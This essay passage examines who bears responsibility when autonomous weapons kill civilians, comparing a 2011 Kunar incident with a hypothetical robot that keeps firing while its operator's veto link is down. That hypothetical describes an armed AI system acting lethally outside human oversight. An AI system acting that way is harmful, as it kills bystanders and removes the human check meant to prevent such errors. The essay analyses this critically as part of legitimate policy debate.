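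One of CNA's cases from Afghanistan is a useful place to start asking who would be responsible. On 15 May 2011, American soldiers in the mountains of Kunar province saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. The soldiers had been attacked every day that week, and the enemy had used a nearby position before. Nobody on the ridge wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the shoulder. The commander approved an attack. It killed a girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

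Now suppose an armed robot holds the post. The commander has set it to attack anyone digging on the ridge if the software estimates at least an 80% probability that the person has a weapon. An operator switches it on each morning and can veto its attacks, but today the link fails for ten minutes, and the developer has built the robot to continue without it. The software estimates an 85% probability that one girl's sickle is a weapon. The robot fires and kills her, as its rules allow.

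| Person | What he could foresee | What he could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | An 80% threshold will sometimes be wrong; villagers may use the ridge | Asked the local police who goes there, raised the threshold, or required approval |
| Operator | The link may fail | Reported earlier failures, or kept the robot off if he knew of children nearby |
| Developer | Farm tools can look like rifles at a distance | Tested the software on farm tools, published the error rates, or locked the gun when the link dropped |

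On these facts, the commander seems to bear the most responsibility. He chose the threshold, and he could have learned about the grass-cutting from one conversation. The developer shares the responsibility if he never tested the software on farm tools, and bears more of it if he knew about the problem and hid it. The operator could do nothing during those ten minutes. If he had seen the children arrive at dawn and switched the robot on anyway, he might be the most to blame.

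It is much less clear that anyone committed a crime. As CNA notes, the law reserves war crimes for intentional acts and serious negligence. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, explains the worry that this leaves an accountability gap. A machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law can't deter it. The person who activated it is easier to hold responsible, but it can seem unfair to blame him for something he couldn't predict. That excuse is weak in the ridge case, because anyone who sets a threshold of 80% knows that some of the people who score above it will be unarmed.

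Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that the real attack in Kunar has the same gap, since CNA treats it as an honest mistake and a family whose daughter dies that way may never see anybody punished. But in Kunar, one commander approved an attack on those particular people, and an investigator could ask him what he had seen and why he had believed it. In the robot's case, three people made separate decisions, perhaps months apart, and each can truthfully say that the death also depended on the other two.

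The Geneva expert group agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the robot but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among people. Deveraux would have investigators with enough technical expertise to find software faults examine the whole mission. He doesn't think a commander must lose his job whenever a mission goes wrong. An army could go further and record, before each mission, who chose the threshold and who checked that no civilians used the area, which would make it harder for those involved to blame each other.

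### Would better results settle it?

Some of these disagreements are about facts. CNA suggests comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. Suppose a fair comparison found that robots under advance rules killed half as many civilians as soldiers did on the same missions. Critics who had predicted more misidentification, or more harm from outdated orders, should then change their minds, at least about missions of that kind. CNA suggests that the legal duty to take feasible precautions might in that case favour using the robots. If the robots instead killed twice as many civilians as the soldiers did, the robots' defenders should change their minds.

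No such figures exist for armed ground robots, and they would be hard to get. A robot might look safer only because commanders had used it in places with fewer people.

Other disagreements are about values, so no result would settle them. Deveraux says that an army needs less certainty about a target when the enemy is overrunning its position than when it plans a strike in advance. Many soldiers would agree, but the answer depends on how many civilians an army may put at risk to save its own troops.

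Boulanin and colleagues describe a similar split among the experts at their workshop. Some thought that technology might one day overcome the difficulties of having machines apply the law, so that users would need less control as weapons improved. Others held that the law requires people to make the value judgments in an attack, however good the machine is. A more accurate robot wouldn't refute this second view, because it is a reading of the law, whereas the first is partly a forecast about technology.

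The objection that nobody considered the person who died doesn't depend on accuracy either. Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who counts dignity among the problems with meaningful human control, along with compliance and responsibility. One reply is that being thought about first doesn't help a girl on a ridge who is then killed, and if robots could halve the number of such deaths, it would be hard to tell the families of those who could have been saved that deliberation mattered more. But a person who considers a target can also spare someone the rules allow him to kill. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep under a tree may decide to leave him alone, whereas a robot will do so only if somebody has programmed it to.
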